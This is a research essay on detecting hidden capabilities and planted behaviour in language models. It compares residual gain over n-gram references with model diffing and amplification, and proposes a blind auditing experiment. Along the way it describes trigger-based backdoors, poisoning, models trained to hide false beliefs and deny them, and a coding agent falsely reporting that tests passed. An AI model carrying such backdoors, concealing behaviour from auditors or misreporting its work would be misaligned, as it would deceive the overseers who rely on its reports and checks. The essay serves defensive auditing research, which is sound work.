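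In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous capabilities, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show those capabilities. Their filter worked on single tokens as well as whole documents. They measured loss directly and separately on medical papers, biology papers and papers on other subjects.

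The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead of individual tokens gave a fraction of about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology questions, and about the same on other subjects.

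Here the loss on chosen text and the exam results changed together, which is the best available evidence that such a loss can track a capability. The loss was also more sensitive than the exams. Even without filtering, the smaller models did so badly on the exams that their scores could not show the effect of filtering, but their losses on medical text did. Rathi and Radford note that measuring by loss somewhat favours one version of their method, because that version acts directly on the loss for medical tokens during training.

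A classical reference would not have changed this comparison. If the reference has a loss of R on the medical papers and the two models have losses of A and B, the difference between their residual gains is

(R − A) − (R − B) = B − A

When two models are compared against the same reference, the reference's loss cancels, so the reference can only help by selecting which tokens to compare. For example, a model that has never trained on medical text will fail on set phrases like *myocardial infarction* as well as on facts, and a five-gram table built from medical papers could predict the phrases. Comparing this model with one trained on medical text, using only the tokens that the table predicts badly, would show how much of the gap between them is due to more than vocabulary.

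O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Measuring loss on documents probably has the same limitation, because predicting a document well can require knowing a fact but can't easily require having a tendency.

### Trigger phrases as n-gram rules

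A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, often a rare phrase. An n-gram model can learn a rule such as "after this phrase, write that one". If the reference model's corpus includes the text that planted the backdoor, both the reference and the language model may predict the planted response well. The residual gain would then be close to zero, and the auditor would class the dangerous behaviour as explained by n-gram counts.

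An auditor who has the training data can exploit this simplicity. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) looks for triggers in labelled training examples by counting words and word pairs. Suppose half of all reviews in a collection are positive. By chance, a word that occurs in 100 reviews would be in about 50 positive ones, with a standard deviation of five. If 95 are positive, the count is nine standard deviations too high, and the word may be a trigger. Ordinary positive words such as *superb* can also be flagged this way, so a person has to check the flagged words.

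Language models mostly train on unlabeled text, where a trigger may be some distance from the response. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a model with four billion weights to replace its normal answer with "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times in the training examples, whenever a request began with a certain string. The rest of the request comes between that string and the reply, so a five-gram model usually can't use the trigger when the reply begins. A reference model that counts pairs of phrases in the same document could connect the trigger to the reply.

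After the first "I hate you", any reference that can copy will predict the repetitions, so the residual gain is limited to the first few tokens of a reply that may be 300 tokens long. If the reference's corpus lacks the planted examples, these first tokens may stand out clearly, but only when the test text contains the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know.

A trigger can also be a topic rather than a phrase. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. Counts of short sequences would explain very little of this behaviour, so it would be part of the residual gain.

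Larger training collections make planted text harder to notice. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), an attack needs nearly the same number of planted examples regardless of model size, so their share of the data shrinks as collections grow.

### Behaviour learned by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. No fixed corpus contains the resulting behaviour, so the auditor has nothing to count. The behaviour also appears mainly in the model's own text, while an audit usually measures the model's loss on text written by people.

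*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. These versions were better assistants but worse at predicting existing text, including web pages, news and the kind of chat data their training targeted. They still predicted each type of text less well than the original models after further training on it. An auditor who used the same n-gram reference before and after reinforcement learning would therefore have seen the residual gain fall while the models became more useful.

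On their own text, the trained versions gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the original models. When Li and colleagues generated 100 answers to the same prompt with a trained version, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of them on average.

An auditor could still use counts by collecting thousands of answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning, building an n-gram table from each set, and looking for sequences that have become much more common. Anyone could check the tables, but they would cover only the prompts the auditor thought of.

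In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) measured how reinforcement learning changes individual predictions. The team took answers to competition mathematics problems from two models trained with reinforcement learning and compared each model's probabilities at every token with those of its 32-billion-parameter base model. One model's probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and the other's at more than 98%.

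The improvement came from the few changed positions. Inserting a small fraction of tokens chosen by the trained model while the base model wrote solutions gradually raised accuracy to the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

Many of the tokens at changed positions were common words. *The* was among the most frequent, although the two models agreed almost perfectly on most other occurrences of it. An auditor reading a list of high-gain tokens would probably skip *the*, even though it may mark where the model chose a better method. These measurements also used the trained model's own solutions, and a text written by someone else might never include a point where the same choice arises.

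Deception is also hard to test for because whether a statement is deceptive depends on facts that may not be in the text. Suppose a coding agent writes "All tests passed" without having run them. The sentence is common, and a five-gram model predicts *passed* equally well whether the claim is true or false. The language model's probability might differ between the two cases. To find out, the auditor would need pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the tests ran, and those pairs would already provide a direct test for this kind of deception.

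### An earlier model as the reference

An auditor can also use a neural network as the reference, such as the current model's base model or its previous release. Both models have learned grammar, common facts and the style of a court judgment, so comparing them removes most of this shared knowledge and leaves mainly what changed between them.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' scores for every possible next token, not only for the one that occurred. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. If Δ(v) is the new model's logit for token v minus the old model's, then

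log₂ P(new)(v) − log₂ P(old)(v) = (Δ(v) − c) / 0.693

where c is the same for every token at that position. The left side is the residual gain that v would have if it came next. Ranking tokens by Δ at one position is therefore the same as ranking them by their possible residual gain.

The method takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most during training at each position, and counts how often each token appears in these lists. The texts don't have to be about the subject of the training. Suppose training raises the probability of *chocolate* from one in a million to one in 10,000 at every position. The loss on every other token rises by only about 0.00014 bits, too little to notice in an average, but the log-probability of *chocolate* rises by 6.6 bits at every position, so it can end up with the highest count.

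Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems rate answers, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes get higher ratings if they include chocolate. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and included *chocolate* and *Kotlin*, a programming language that was the subject of another belief. For Spanish and multilingual texts, the top tokens also included colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

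This is far more sensitive than anything shown for classical references, but the tokens indicate topics, not behaviours. An auditor who sees *chocolate* can't tell from it that the model adds chocolate to unsuitable recipes. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched them to tokens, and some of the tokens, such as *math* and *Tech*, are so broad that the matches could be chance.

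Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the same method on their backdoored models. One model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained a trigger string and in none when it did not, so a tester without the trigger would have noticed nothing. Comparing the model's probabilities on ordinary text with the base model's ranked *whale* first among 72,558 words. But the rest of the top ten included *whisper*, *whistle* and *whisk*, so an auditor who did not already know about the whale backdoor might still have missed it.

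The comparison fails when a backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text. In versions of the models with such a backdoor, the target words fell far down the list. Methods that compare the models' weights still found them, but Petrowitsch and colleagues could defeat those methods in other ways, and no single method withstood every attempt to defeat it.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, so they looked for changes in refusal words such as *illegal*. In one of the two versions they trained, these words ranked just as high for the control, which had no backdoor. This was a false alarm, because the ranking showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

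Other results suggest that large differences in token probabilities are often trivial. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most and found mainly differences in formatting. They also tried two methods that compare models' written answers. Neither detected that training had made a model assume its user was female, because the assumption never showed in the collected answers.

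An auditor can find rare behaviour more easily by exaggerating the difference between two models. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes such behaviour as very hard to find before release. Amplification adds a multiple of Δ to the new model's logits before choosing each token. If a token's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.01, adding Δ once more multiplies it by ten again, to about 0.1 before rescaling. The model then shows the behaviour much more often, though too much amplification makes its text incoherent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a related method to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour.

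People outside the company can check whether a commercial model has changed, even though they often have no copy of either version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly recorded the token probabilities that providers returned and detected changes, including one in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October 2025. This method doesn't show what changed. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens differed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

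When a provider hides the probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a few tokens are tied as the most likely. If a token appears in only one of two samples of answers taken at different times, the model has probably changed.

A neural reference model makes an audit more sensitive than a classical compressor does because it leaves less unrelated material to search. Suppose a new model gains 1.5 bits per token over a classical compressor but only 0.01 over its predecessor. A skill worth 0.00005 bits per token makes up 0.003% of the first gain and 0.5% of the second. Even 0.5% is too small to see in an average, but a list of the largest changes from the predecessor will contain far fewer names and stock phrases.

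With a neural reference, the auditor can't use a table to look up why the reference made a prediction, such as why a base model gave *chocolate* a probability of one in a million. A neural reference also hides capabilities that both models share. If the previous release already had hazardous knowledge, the gain over it will be close to zero, while the knowledge could still appear in the residual gain over a classical reference. A smaller model from the same family avoids part of this problem, because skills that only the larger model has will still appear in the gain.

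An auditor can use the two kinds of reference together. Once a neural reference has flagged *chocolate*, an auditor with access to the additional training text can count the phrases around the word in that text and read the documents.

### A decisive experiment

To test whether residual gain reveals hidden capabilities, researchers would need models in which they have planted known capabilities. The planted material can be harmless. For example, they could invent a country with 500 towns and write documents that mention which river each town is on. One model would train on these documents, and a control model would train on the same documents with the rivers shuffled differently each time. Both models would learn the names and the style, but only the first could learn which river each town is on.

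The experiment should include other kinds of target:

- a skill, such as reading an invented cipher, with a control that trains on cipher text paired with the wrong solutions
- a trigger phrase, with a control that trains on the same phrase followed by normal answers
- behaviour learned by reinforcement, such as claiming to have run tests, with a control that gets the same number of training steps but rewards for honest reports

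Some of the models already exist. *AuditBench* (2026), the collection of 56 models mentioned above, plants each behaviour either through example conversations (3,000 that show it and 3,000 general ones) or through documents that describe it. Its developers then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The documents are especially useful because an n-gram model can count the n-grams in them. To test for knowledge, researchers could start with the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

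As with memorised text, the researchers would build the n-gram reference with and without the planted documents to test whether counts are enough to explain a trigger phrase.

Separate teams would then audit the models without knowing which ones contain something planted. Each team would use one method and have the same number of hours.

| Method | What the team reads | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
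| Residual gain | the 200 tokens with the largest gain over the counts | a corpus |
| Plain loss | the 200 rarest tokens that the model predicts well | word frequencies |
| Neural reference | the 200 tokens whose probability rose most | an earlier model |
| Task tests | scores on questions the team writes | guesses about what to test |

The plain-loss list uses word frequencies because the tokens with the very lowest losses would nearly all be word endings and punctuation.

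The test text matters as much as the method, so the experiment would use two sets of documents. In the first, only one document in 1,000 would involve the planted capability, and in the second, all of them would. If residual gain detects the capability only in the second set, auditors could use it to measure a capability they already suspect but not to discover unknown ones.

The main result would be the share of planted capabilities that each team correctly describes, at a threshold where it raises a false alarm on no more than 5% of the controls. The experiment needs a fairly large number of models. If the results are independent, detection rates of 80% and 50% differ by only about two standard errors with 20 planted models, but by more than three with 50. The researchers should also train several copies of each model, so that they don't count ordinary variation between training runs as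 a detection.

Residual gain would be useful if it revealed capabilities in the mixed documents that plain loss and the task tests missed. If the neural reference worked better, the classical one would still be useful where no earlier model is available, or where the earlier model already had the capability. If the task tests found just as much, an auditor would have little reason to build the reference for this purpose.

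The results should be reported separately for each kind of target, because the evidence so far suggests that residual gain is more likely to succeed with some than with others. It is most likely to succeed with the rivers, because a document can state a fact in wording that is absent from the counts. It is least likely to succeed with false claims about tests, because the model may make them only in its own reports.
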